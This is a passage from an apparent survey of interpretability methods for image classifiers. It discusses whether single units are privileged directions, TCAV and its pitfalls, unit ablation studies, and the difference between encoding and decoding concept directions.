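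Every method requires the researcher to choose how many directions to look for, either directly or through a threshold. PCA is the least sensitive to this choice, because its first ten components are the same whether the researcher asks for ten or a hundred. With the other methods, changing the number can change all the directions. In the ResNet-18, increasing the number of clustering detectors from 384 to 448 and then 512 raised the variety measure from 28.0 to 32.1 and then 37.8. In the Inception-v3, the measure fell from 28.0 to 25.8 before rising to 32.1. If NMF has as many parts as the layer has channels, it can return the single units, which reconstruct every activation vector perfectly.

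PCA finds the same directions every time, apart from their signs, unless two components have equal variance. NMF, k-means and SAEs usually start from random values and can reach different solutions on each run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited by Hesse and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. The 2023 clustering method avoids a random start by starting from the single units, but this could favour solutions close to those units.

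The choice of images also affects which directions are found. O'Mahony and colleagues list their method's dependence on the images used for clustering as a limitation. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) compared five dictionary learning methods on four vision models and found that small changes to the dataset could change an SAE's directions significantly. Older methods were more stable, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

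As a remedy, the paper requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1. This keeps the directions close to the data and makes them more stable, but it can also exclude the correct direction. For example, if fur appears only on grass in the dataset, with activation vectors such as (4, 2) and (4, 4), no weighted average of these vectors points along (1, 0), the direction for fur alone.

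## Are single units special among directions?

Labelling a layer's units one by one makes sense only if units are more likely than other directions to represent a concept. Early results seemed to conflict, partly because some researchers compared units with random directions and others compared them with directions chosen by an algorithm.

### Random directions and top images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made the comparison by looking at top images. They took a set of images that the network hadn't seen in training and searched it for the ones that came closest to

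x′ = argmax_x φ(x) · e_i

where φ(x) holds a layer's activations on image x and e_i is the direction of unit i. Then they replaced e_i with a random direction v and searched again. They did this in a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and in AlexNet with ImageNet validation images. They don't name the AlexNet layer for this test, but their introduction discusses the units of the last feature layer.

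The top images for a single unit looked alike, and so did those for a random direction. The digits for one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Some descriptions were equally awkward for both, such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" for a unit and "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke" for a random direction. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the natural basis, in which each direction is a single unit, is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning seems to lie in the whole space of activations.

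Szegedy and colleagues judged a few rows of pictures by eye and gave no score. Even an arbitrary direction can produce a row of similar top images. Suppose a layer has two channels, and images of three different digits give activation vectors close to (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3). Projecting them onto the arbitrary direction (0.8, 0.6) gives about 3.2, 2.4 and 4.2, so the top images all show the third digit. Projecting them onto another, (0.6, −0.8), gives about 2.4, −3.2 and −0.6, so the top images all show the first. Late layers tend to group images by class, and some class has to lie furthest along any direction. Similar top images are therefore weak evidence that a direction is meaningful. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis doesn't explain how a layer behaves on the rest of the images.

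### Rotating a whole layer

Bau and colleagues tested the claim in 2017 with Network Dissection. If interpretable concepts appear in most directions, replacing the units with random directions should change which concepts are found but not how many. If training aligns concepts with units, the replacement should reduce the number of concepts found.

Bau and colleagues filled a 256 × 256 matrix with random numbers and used the Gram–Schmidt procedure to turn it into a set of vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The resulting matrix, Q, is a random rotation. Multiplying an activation vector f(x) by Q gives 256 new numbers, each the projection of f(x) on a random direction. The researchers then treated these numbers as units and ran Network Dissection on them. In the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on Places, this produced the 80% drop in unique detectors mentioned earlier.

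They also tried smaller rotations, written Q^α, with α between 0 and 1. A rotation in 256 dimensions can be split into rotations in 128 separate planes, each with its own angle, and Q^α turns every plane by α times its angle. For example, if Q turns one plane by 80 degrees, Q^0.25 turns it by 20. The number of unique detectors fell gradually as the rotation grew and the directions moved away from the units.

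None of this affects what the network can do. Suppose fur gives the activation vector (4, 0) and sky gives (0, 4). A rotation by 45 degrees turns these into (2.83, −2.83) and (2.83, 2.83). The first new coordinate is the same for both, so it can't tell fur from sky, but the pair of coordinates still can. If g is the rest of the network, one can define a new version that undoes the rotation first:

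g′(r) = g(Qᵀr)

Since QᵀQ leaves every vector unchanged, g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)). The rotated network therefore produces the same output for every image, but has only a fifth as many unique detectors, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee interpretable units.

This result comes from one layer of one network, and the count depends on which concepts Broden labels. Units and random directions might both respond to things that Broden doesn't label, and it isn't obvious why this would affect random directions so much more.

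The result can also be reconciled with the 2013 pictures, because a random direction can respond most strongly to ten similar images and slightly less strongly to a mix of unrelated ones. Szegedy and colleagues looked at around ten images per direction. Broden's 60,000 images have about 10 million positions in this layer, so a threshold at the top 0.5% selects about 50,000 of them.

### An automatic interpretability index

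Klindt and colleagues compared units with directions that an algorithm had chosen, and replaced the human judge with a formula. Their interpretability index for a direction u is the average similarity between its M = 5 top images:

II(u) = (1/M²) Σ_j Σ_k sim(x_j, x_k)

(The published formula divides by M, which changes only the scale.) Their main measure of similarity, LPIPS, uses learned weights to compare the activations that two images produce in several layers of another trained image network, such as AlexNet.

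To compare LPIPS with human judgments, they used people's choices from the 2023 prediction tests. A program took the same nine example images for a unit and chose whichever of the two new images was more similar to any of the examples. In the first two of a ResNet-50's four stages, its choices predicted people's with an AUC of up to 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5. The match was worse in later stages. People had judged only units, so the comparison doesn't show how well the index works for other directions.

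Klindt and colleagues therefore concentrated on the first stage of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, comparing its 256 units with 256 directions found by k-means. On average, the k-means directions scored higher than both the units and the directions from PCA, NMF and independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose outputs are statistically independent. Sparse autoencoders also scored higher than the units, but the best one averaged −0.0188 against −0.0159 for k-means, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better.

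In the prediction task, k-means directions also beat units when the program measured similarity by average colour or class label instead of LPIPS. The gain was largest for colour and smallest for labels.

Even so, the index probably favours k-means, because k-means groups images with similar activations and LPIPS also rates images as similar when their activations are similar, though in a different network. The main comparison also covers just one early layer of a network trained on very small images, so it is weak evidence about dog detectors in the late layers of an ImageNet network.

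The most important qualification is that the k-means directions already beat the units when Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on an untrained network with random weights. At least part of the gap must therefore come from the images and the design of the network rather than from learning. Training did change what the directions and units responded to. Colour predicted their responses well before training, and class labels became better predictors afterwards.

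### How units can beat random directions and still lose

The rotation experiment and the k-means result are compatible, because units can be better than most directions without being the best. Suppose a layer with 256 units represents "dog" along a direction that has a cosine of 0.7 with unit 12. If the layer's activation increases by 1 along the "dog" direction, the projection on that direction rises by 1 and the activation of unit 12 rises by 0.7. The projection on a random direction typically changes by only about 0.06, since a random direction in 256 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/16 in size with any given direction. A researcher would therefore conclude that units are special after comparing unit 12 with random directions, but not after comparing it with the "dog" direction.

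Klindt and colleagues' own data contain both effects. They added up the activations of every pair of units in the layer, after putting them on a common scale, and compared the index of the sum with that of the better unit in the pair:

synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

Most pairs of units had negative synergy, so adding a second unit usually reduced interpretability. But a good fraction of the sums were more interpretable than either unit alone, and the units with the lowest scores could improve the most. When the researchers moved gradually from one k-means centre to another, the interpretability index dropped sharply in between, which suggests that a direction halfway between two interpretable directions is often not interpretable itself.

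The 2023 method of Doumanoglou and colleagues provides better evidence because it also rotates the natural basis, though with a learned rotation instead of a random one. The rotated directions did better overall than single units on scores based on Network Dissection. Fong and Vedaldi trained combinations of units on labels, and these also usually beat the best single unit.

Szegedy and colleagues were probably wrong that random directions are as good as units, at least for matching named concepts. Later evidence better supports their doubt that units are the right basis for interpreting a layer.

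### Why the ReLU singles out the axes

It isn't obvious why units should have any advantage. In a purely linear network, they would have no reason to. If the next layer multiplies the activation vector f by a matrix of weights W, then

W f = (W Qᵀ)(Q f)

for any rotation Q. One could rotate the layer, put the reverse rotation into the next layer's weights, and get a network that computes the same thing with completely different units. Nothing in the task would favour one version over the other.

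A ReLU between the layers breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, it turns the vector (4, −2) into (4, 0). If one first rotates (4, −2) by the same 45 degrees as before, the result is (1.41, −4.24), which the ReLU turns into (1.41, 0). Rotating this back gives (1, 1), not (4, 0). Apart from reordering the units or multiplying them by positive numbers, changing the basis before the ReLU generally changes the result. (Bau and colleagues could rotate a layer without affecting the output because they rotated activations that the network had already computed, and undid the rotation before the next step.)

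*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for a basis that the network's design singles out in this way. Features are more likely to line up with units in such a basis. If only one feature uses a unit, the unit's ReLU can cut off weak, unwanted activation without disturbing other features. If a feature is spread over ten units, all ten cut-offs also affect whatever else those units carry. But the paper stresses that features often don't line up with units. Superposition favors spreading them out instead.

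Klindt and colleagues suggest that the ReLU should make units that are often active alone easier to interpret. With three units, there are eight combinations of positive and negative values before the ReLU. The ReLU leaves the all-positive combination unchanged and sets the all-negative one to zero. Of the other six, three leave two units active and three leave only one. A unit that is active alone has to carry all the remaining information. In their data, units whose activity rose and fell with that of the rest of the layer had lower interpretability scores, which fits this explanation but is only a correlation.

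#### Changing the activation function

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested the cause more directly by moving the special directions away from the units. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on MNIST and CIFAR images, using activation functions that worked along a chosen set of directions instead of along the units. One network applied tanh, an S-shaped function, along 48 directions in a layer of 24 units.

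To find out where the activation vectors lay, Bird took two of the chosen directions at a time and swept a narrow cone through the plane between them. At each angle θ, he recorded the share of activation vectors inside the cone:

share(θ) = (number of vectors whose cosine with the cone's centre is at least 0.9) / (total number of vectors)

A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees. Before training, few vectors fell inside the cone at any angle. After training, the share of vectors inside the cone peaked near the directions along which the activation function acted, and the vectors did not tend to gather around the units. No activation function came just before the measured layer, so the pattern came from the learned weights and not from clipping.

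The experiment gives good evidence that units are special because of the activation function. But the networks were tiny, and vectors can gather around a direction without that direction representing a concept, as Bird acknowledges. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), a follow-up, notes that the experiment didn't include activation functions that treat all directions alike, so it couldn't establish whether the clustering depends on having special directions.

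Bird also lists other parts of a network that might single out directions, including normalisation, regularisation and the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. He chose settings that should have little such effect. A standard convolutional network may have several of these influences at once, and nobody yet knows how they combine, which may be one reason the question is still open. In 2025, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cited the 2013 result as a challenge to the idea that units are special, alongside the argument that the answer depends on the architecture.

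### Whether retraining gives the same units

If the natural basis is special, one might expect two networks trained from different random starting weights to end up with similar units. Khosla and Williams (2023) developed a score for this similarity in *Soft Matching Distance*. When the two layers being compared have the same number of units, the score pairs each unit in one layer with a unit in the other so that the average correlation between their activations is as high as possible. When the layers differ in size, a unit can be split among several partners. Rotating one of the layers can change this score, although it leaves many common similarity measures unchanged.

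One study found that the responses of individual units in deep layers matched across networks better than chance. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, units also matched better in the natural basis than after a rotation like the one Bau and colleagues used. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the Broden dataset or on anyone's idea of what counts as a concept.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also found that networks don't learn representations that work equally well in any basis, so the directions of individual units matter. But when it paired up units across networks, the units of two trained networks matched less well than those of two networks with random weights, except at the narrowest width tested.

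The two studies use different baselines. Units in two trained networks can resemble each other more than random directions do and still resemble each other less than they did before training. Two networks can also both have a privileged basis without having units for the same features. One might have a unit for fur, while the other has separate units for short and long fur.

### The polytope objection

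All these comparisons assume that directions are the right thing to look for. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept corresponds to a fixed direction and projecting an activation vector onto that direction detects the concept. On this view, the vector's length along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present and doesn't affect which concept it is.

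Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, object that length can matter to later layers in another way. Suppose an activation vector has strength s along some direction, and two later units respond to it with max(0, s − 1) and max(0, 3s − 9). At s = 2, their activations are 1 and 0. At s = 5, they are 4 and 6. Lengthening the vector without changing its direction has therefore changed the direction of the activations in the later layer. In a fully linear network without biases, the two later activations would keep the same ratio.

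This happens in real networks. InceptionV1 classified a photograph of a cougar as a cheetah when Black and colleagues scaled up a hidden layer's activations for the image.

They propose describing a layer by regions instead. Within each region, the same later units are on and the others are off, so the rest of the network acts as a single linear function plus a constant. The regions are polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes such as polygons and cubes. A direction has a consistent effect within one polytope but may have a different effect in another.

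If these regions matter for meaning, more boundaries should separate images of different classes than images of the same class. Black and colleagues counted the units in later layers that switched on or off between two activation vectors and divided by the distance between the vectors. This ratio was slightly higher for images of different classes. The difference grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network.

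Another prediction was less accurate. If a direction's meaning changes at boundaries, then scaling an activation vector should change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. In InceptionV1, the boundaries were densest about halfway between the original vector and zero. Scaling the vector up also changed the class, although there were few boundaries in that range.

Defenders of the view that features are directions can object that the scaling test pushes activations far outside the range the network normally produces. Black and colleagues agree, but they argue that this view doesn't define where the normal range ends. Their results also give the view some support, because the directions they found with NMF, including those in InceptionV1, mostly had a single meaning. This suggests that some directions keep their meaning across many polytopes.

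The objection also matters less for detecting a concept than for predicting its effects. Doubling an activation vector doubles its projection on a direction, whatever happens in later layers, and researchers set a detector's threshold using activations from ordinary images. Effects are harder to predict because, when several features are present at once, their overlaps can push a later unit above or below its threshold. Black and colleagues argue that even a researcher with a complete list of feature directions would have to do the calculation to know which units will fire.

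Polytopes describe that calculation exactly in a ReLU network, but their number grows exponentially with the number of units. Grouping similar polytopes makes them more manageable, but Black and colleagues had no way to break the groups into features that people could understand separately. They weren't sure the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

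## Does the network use what a detector finds?

A projection measures how strongly a direction is present in an image's activations, but not whether later layers use it. Researchers usually check this by calculating how a class score would respond to a small change along the direction, or by removing the direction and measuring how much the network's performance drops.

### The derivative of a class score

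Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs for the first kind of check. Let z be a layer's activations for one image, and let h_k(z) be the score that the rest of the network computes from them for class k. For a CAV v of length 1, the sensitivity of the class to the concept is the directional derivative

S = lim (ε → 0) [h_k(z + εv) − h_k(z)] / ε = ∇h_k(z) · v

The gradient ∇h_k(z) gives the rate at which the class score changes with each activation. For example, if the score is 3a₂ + max(0, a₁ − 2), the gradient is (0, 3) for an image with activation vector (1, 4) and (1, 3) for an image with activation vector (5, 4). The derivative along (1, 0) is therefore 0 for the first image and 1 for the second, so a small change along the same direction can affect the score for one image but not for another.

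Testing with CAVs (TCAV) summarises these derivatives over a whole class:

TCAV score = (images of class k with S > 0) / (images of class k)

If moving towards "striped" would raise the zebra score in 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. The score ignores the size of the derivative, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. A score of 0.9 for stripes and 0.6 for dots therefore doesn't mean stripes have one and a half times the effect of dots.

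In GoogLeNet and Inception-v3, Kim and colleagues found the expected high scores for "red" in fire engines and "striped" in zebras. They also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had gender among its classes.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV where the answer was known, using four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. The captions were always correct for one network and increasingly often wrong for the others. Accuracy was then measured on pictures without captions, where it stays high only if a network has learned to use the picture. By this measure, all four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, and the TCAV scores matched this result. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and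 so did the TCAV score for the picture.

This is good evidence that TCAV can tell two sources of information apart. But a caption and a cucumber look nothing alike, and the CAVs for the pictures came from images of the classes themselves. Separating a dog from the grass around it would be harder. (Fifty people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a class score, identified the more important source only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.)

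A more realistic case is a medical network that graded eye photographs for damage caused by diabetes, on a scale from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and its sensitivity to these aneurysms is a plausible cause.

### Testing a score for significance

A CAV trained on random images has a TCAV score too. If both training sets are random, swapping them reverses the CAV's sign and turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3. Scores from meaningless CAVs should therefore average 0.5.

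Kim and colleagues use a score of 0.5 as their baseline. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score across repeated training runs differs from this baseline, and they halve the usual significance level to correct for testing two hypotheses. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but did not pass the test.

With the usual 500 runs, however, very small effects can pass the test. If the scores have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the t-statistic is about 4.5, which is highly significant. The test also can't detect a mistake that all the runs share, such as grass in every dog photograph. A significant result shows that the learned direction consistently affects the class, but the effect may come from something other than the named concept.

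### Scores close to the output

In networks such as ResNet and Inception, the last step is linear. The score for class k is r_k · z + b_k, where r_k holds the class's weights. For every image, the gradient with respect to z is r_k, so the derivative along a CAV v is r_k · v. The TCAV score in the layer before this step can therefore only be 0 or 1, as Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-TCAV*.

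Suppose r_k = (3, −1). The direction (1, 0) has a derivative of 3, and the direction (0.32, 0.95) has a derivative of about 0.01. Both have a TCAV score of 1. A direction in this layer can therefore have a perfect score and almost no effect, so reporting r_k · v itself is more informative.

The same thing happens one step earlier if only averaging separates the last convolutional block from the linear layer. Aslam and colleagues trained an Inception-v3 to distinguish blond hair from other hair, and tested the concept "necktie" for the class of people who aren't blond. In the last convolutional block, CAVs from SVMs had a mean score of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507 over 30 runs. Sixteen scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0 would give exactly these figures. So the mean is near one half because the sign of the effect varied among the 30 CAVs, not because neckties matter for half of the people.

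Replacing the SVM's direction with the PatternCAV, which Aslam and colleagues call SignalCAV, gave a score of 1 in every run. They consider this score correct because 99.35% of the blond people in the dataset wear no necktie, so the network could have learned to treat ties as evidence against blond hair. That is plausible, but ties also tend to appear with men's faces and suits, and the PatternCAV, as a difference of averages, would also include those in every run.

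Aslam and colleagues suggest using the layer before the linear step as a stand-in for the last few layers, since one inner product there replaces a gradient calculation for every image. They measure agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average difference between their TCAV scores. With PatternCAVs, agreement was usually above 0.75 for the last few blocks. Some of this agreement follows from the arithmetic, because averaging is linear, so the final block of a ResNet-50 or Inception-v3 and the layer before the linear step give the same PatternCAV sign for the same images.

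The exceptions are large. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, agreement was 1.000 in the last block, 0.662 in the one before, and 0.244 three blocks before that. In a DenseNet that classified faces, agreement was only 0.200 even in the closest layer. SVMs did better on ImageNet, and Aslam and colleagues recommend them there. Measuring an earlier layer directly would be safer.

### Removing single units

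A derivative describes a very small change and can miss a large effect. Suppose a class score rises with a unit's activation until the activation reaches 1 and then stays flat. At an activation of 5, the derivative is zero, but silencing the unit lowers the score by 1. Ablation, the removal of a unit or direction, measures this larger change. For a direction u of length 1, it replaces the activation vector x with

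x′ = x − (u · x)u

For a single unit, this sets the unit's activation to zero and leaves the others alone.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) removed one unit at a time from AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet or Places. It then measured accuracy on validation images, overall and for each class, without retraining the networks.

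Unit 115 in the fifth layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half the units in the layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

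Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that units selective for one class are no more important to overall accuracy than other units, and suggested that studying selective units could mislead people. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the result for overall accuracy, but found that removing a more selective unit tended to do more damage to the class it affected most. This helped to settle the disagreement over whether selective units matter, because a large loss in one of 365 classes barely changes the average.

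Judging each unit by the largest of its 365 per-class drops exaggerates its importance, because some class is likely to suffer by chance. The comparison with random directions addresses this. To remove a random direction, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated the activations back. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, this generally did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a unit.

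They also tested whether a unit's match with named concepts predicts what the network uses it for. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets to predict, from a unit's IoU with each concept in Broden, the scene class for which removing the unit would harm performance most. On the units of two other AlexNets, it picked the right class out of 365 for 38.67% of units. So the concepts that a unit matches give some information about its role, though the prediction was wrong for most units.

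How much one unit matters also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, randomly switching off half the units of the fifth layer in each training batch. Single units in that layer became much less important to any class, and fewer of them matched a concept. The network was only 2% less accurate, so a network can classify scenes nearly as well when information is spread over many units.

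### Removing groups of units

When information about a class is spread over several units, removing each one alone underestimates their joint importance. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed units cumulatively from AlexNet's fifth layer, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. Averaged over the classes, removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

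In their 2020 ski resort experiment, Bau and colleagues also tested more than the four units described earlier. For each scene class, they ranked the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on training images. They then removed groups of units and measured balanced accuracy on validation images, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance effects for real ones.

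| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Choosing among all 365 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for "ski resort" | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, close to chance, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

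Classes must share some of their top 20 units. With 365 classes and only 512 units, the average unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes matched concepts better than units important to one class or none. This makes sense if, for example, a tree unit helps to recognise forests, parks and ski slopes.

The evidence strongly supports the conclusion that the object detector units play a real role in classification, but it is less certain that the concepts assigned to them do. Removing a "snow" unit removes everything the unit carries, so if it also responds to white walls or clouds, losing those responses contributes to the damage. Ablation shows that the network uses a unit, but researchers need separate evidence of what the unit represents.

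### Why reading and changing need different directions

It's fairly clear which activation changes when a unit is removed, but less clear how a step along a learned direction, such as a CAV, affects the concept.

Take a layer in which channel 1 responds to both dogs and grass, while channel 2 responds only to grass. An activation vector is then

x = αs + βd

where α is the amount of dog, β is the amount of grass, s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1). The vector s is the concept's signal, or encoding direction, because x moves along it when the amount of dog increases. The vector d is a distractor, which here means anything that changes the activations without being part of the concept.

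To read the amount of dog, a detector has to cancel the grass. The direction w = (1, −1) does this:

w · x = α(w · s) + β(w · d) = α · 1 + β · 0 = α

So w is the decoding direction. Projecting on s instead would give α + β, which mixes dogs with grass. A classifier trained to separate images with dogs from images without them will tend towards w, because variation in the grass makes the images harder to separate along s.

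Now suppose the network's score for the class "lawn" is the second coordinate of x, which equals β. Adding a dog doesn't change this score, so the score's gradient, (0, 1), has an inner product of 0 with s. But its inner product with w is −1 (or −0.71 if w is scaled to length 1).

The derivative along w would therefore be negative in every image, and TCAV would give a score of 0. If each training run produced a CAV close to w, the result would also pass the significance test. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses dogs as evidence against lawns.

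The mistake arises because a step along w changes both dog and grass. Since (1, −1) = 2s − d, the step adds two units of dog and removes one unit of grass, and removing the grass lowers the "lawn" score.

(Strictly, the derivative along s also gives a TCAV score of 0, because zero isn't positive. In practice, an estimate of s varies slightly from run to run, so the derivatives would be negative about as often as positive, and the score would average about 0.5.)

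Erasing a concept has the same problem. If α = 3 and β = 2, the activation vector is (5, 2). Subtracting 3s gives (2, 2), which removes the dog and leaves the grass unchanged. Removing the component along w instead gives (3.5, 3.5). A detector using w finds no dog in either result, but the second method increases the amount of grass from 2 to 3.5, which raises the "lawn" score.

### Recovering the encoding direction

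If a researcher already has a decoding direction, its outputs z = w · x can be used to estimate the encoding direction:

ŝ = cov[x, z] / var[z]

The covariance measures how much each channel rises and falls together with z. If z equals α, substituting the model for x gives

ŝ = s + (cov[α, β] / var[α]) d

When α and β are independent, their covariance is zero and the formula returns s exactly. For example, the formula gives (1, 0) for a set of four images in which one has neither grass nor a dog, one has only grass, one has only a dog, and one has both, with each amount equal to 0 or 1.

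The formula fails if dogs and grass tend to occur together. Suppose grass appears in three quarters of the dog images and a quarter of the others, again with amounts of 0 or 1. The fraction in front of d is then 0.5, so ŝ = (1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5). The "lawn" score now has a derivative of 0.5 along ŝ, which suggests that dogs raise the score. The classifier's direction and the corrected one can therefore be wrong in opposite ways.

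*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula to CAVs, replacing z with labels for whether each image contains the concept. With yes-or-no labels, the formula simplifies to the difference between the average activations for images with and without the concept, so the corrected CAV is the PatternCAV.

The paper also shows that rescaling a channel has opposite effects on logistic regression weights and on a PatternCAV. If one channel's activations grow tenfold, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights correctly divides that channel's weight by 10 to keep its output the same. The PatternCAV's entry for that channel grows tenfold, also correctly, because the concept now moves the channel ten times as far.

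### Experiments with corrected CAVs

Pahde and colleagues added artificial concepts to images so that they could compare CAVs with known directions. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a set of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group. They also generated pictures of cartoon birds in ten classes. Each class was defined by one part, such as a particular beak, and the other parts were chosen at random. For each image, the true encoding direction was the difference between its activations with and without the concept.

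In every convolutional layer of a VGG-16, PatternCAVs were closer to this direction than SVM-based CAVs were, but the SVM-based CAVs better separated images with the concept from images without it. The signal and distractor model predicts both results, and they occurred in trained networks as well as in simulated data.

The bird pictures also tested TCAV. A network can classify these birds only by the part that defines each class, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. With PatternCAVs, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in a VGG-16, a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNet. With ordinary CAVs, they were closer to 0.5 in the VGG-16 and the EfficientNet. For some birds defined by their wings, the VGG-16 even appeared to count the wings as evidence against the class.

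All the CAVs reached the maximum in the ResNet-18, which probably means little. If the activations came from the end of the last block, only averaging and a linear layer followed, so any direction would give a score of 0 or 1. The measure also ignores whether the effect is positive or negative.

The most practical test was model correction, which aims to stop a network from using a misleading cue such as a timestamp. Pahde and colleagues retrained the networks for ten more passes through the data with an extra loss, (∇h · v)², which penalises sensitivity along the CAV, v. If v points the wrong way, the network can keep the penalty low and still use the cue. The table shows accuracy on test images with the cue added to every one. "Best ordinary" is the best of four types of classifier-based CAV.

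| Network and cue | Before correction | Best ordinary CAV | PatternCAV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, timestamp | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| VGG-16, brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 54% | 60% | 73% |
| ResNet-18, brightness | 48% | 74% | 67% |
| EfficientNet, timestamp | 55% | 55% | 61% |
| EfficientNet, brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% |

PatternCAVs did best in five of the six cases, with a very large gain for timestamps in the VGG-16. Pahde and colleagues suggest that in the sixth case, other useful signals may correlate with brightness, which would violate the independence assumption.

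The correction sometimes lowered accuracy on images without the cue. Accuracy on clean skin photographs fell from 84% to 76% in the ResNet-18, but only from 82% to 80% in the VGG-16. Results were less clear for a real cue, the sticking plasters that appear in some skin photographs. In the ResNet-18, no CAV changed the accuracy on images with added plasters, and in the EfficientNet the PatternCAV lowered it from 82% to 79%. Plasters had little effect on those two networks to begin with, so there was little to correct.

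Pahde and colleagues say that ordinary CAVs may be a better choice than PatternCAVs for deciding whether an image contains a concept. This fits with earlier results in which PatternCAVs were less accurate than classifiers and responded more to backgrounds. A direction that includes the background can't separate a dog from its usual surroundings, and it will also give misleading derivatives if later layers use those surroundings.

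### Using both directions together

Doumanoglou and colleagues learn an encoding direction for each decoding direction they find by clustering. Their model has many concepts at once, which makes independence harder to achieve. A patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so the amounts of car and tree are negatively correlated across patches.

One remedy is to apply the covariance formula only to patches where the detector finds the concept. Among patches of cars, the strength of the car signal may be independent of everything else, even if cars and trees rarely appear together. The restricted formula needs the graded output of w, because a yes-or-no label would be the same for all these patches. On artificial data where this independence held, the restricted formula recovered the encoding directions perfectly when given the true signal values, and the unrestricted formula was less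 reliable.

The true encoding directions of a real network are unknown, so Doumanoglou and colleagues tested their estimates indirectly. They took images that contained a concept, changed the pixels to increase the projection on the concept's decoding direction, and fitted a line through the activation vectors produced along the way. In a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNet, the cosine between the fitted line and the estimated encoding direction was above 0.7 for about 90% of the directions. The agreement was visibly worse when they estimated the encoding directions from all patches. The test shows how activations move when the detector's output rises, though optimised images may not change the way real photographs do.

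#### Concept contribution maps

A map of w · x shows where a concept is, but not how it affects the predicted class. A concept contribution map combines the two directions to show both. It applies to networks that average the last convolutional layer over its positions and then use a linear layer. The contribution of concept i at position p to class k is

(r_k · ŝ_i) × (α_p,i − α⁰_p,i)

The first factor, which is the same for every image, uses the encoding direction to measure how the class score responds to the concept. The second uses the decoding direction to measure how much more of the concept is present than in a baseline. The baseline is an artificial set of activations meant to make the outputs of the detectors and the network uncertain.

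In the dog and grass example, suppose the class "kennel" has weights (2, −1). Then r_k · s = 2, and a patch with 3 units of dog against a baseline of 1 contributes 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. For "lawn", with weights (0, 1), r_k · s = 0, so the dog's map is blank even though the detector finds the dog. Using w instead of s would change the "kennel" contribution to 6 and give the dog a false contribution of −2 to "lawn".

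The contributions, averaged over the positions, account for the difference between the class scores for the image and the baseline. The match isn't exact, so Doumanoglou and colleagues add a correction for imperfect training and an unexplained remainder. A large remainder would mean that the maps leave out much of what determined the score.

#### Changing a concept's value

A researcher can use the same pair of directions to change a prediction. They read the current amount of a concept with w, choose a new amount, such as the average for patches without the concept, and add the difference along ŝ. Doumanoglou and colleagues use this to ask what the network would have predicted if a concept had been absent. They also use it to correct a network's mistakes, but only in a toy setting, so Pahde and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence that encoding directions help with correction.

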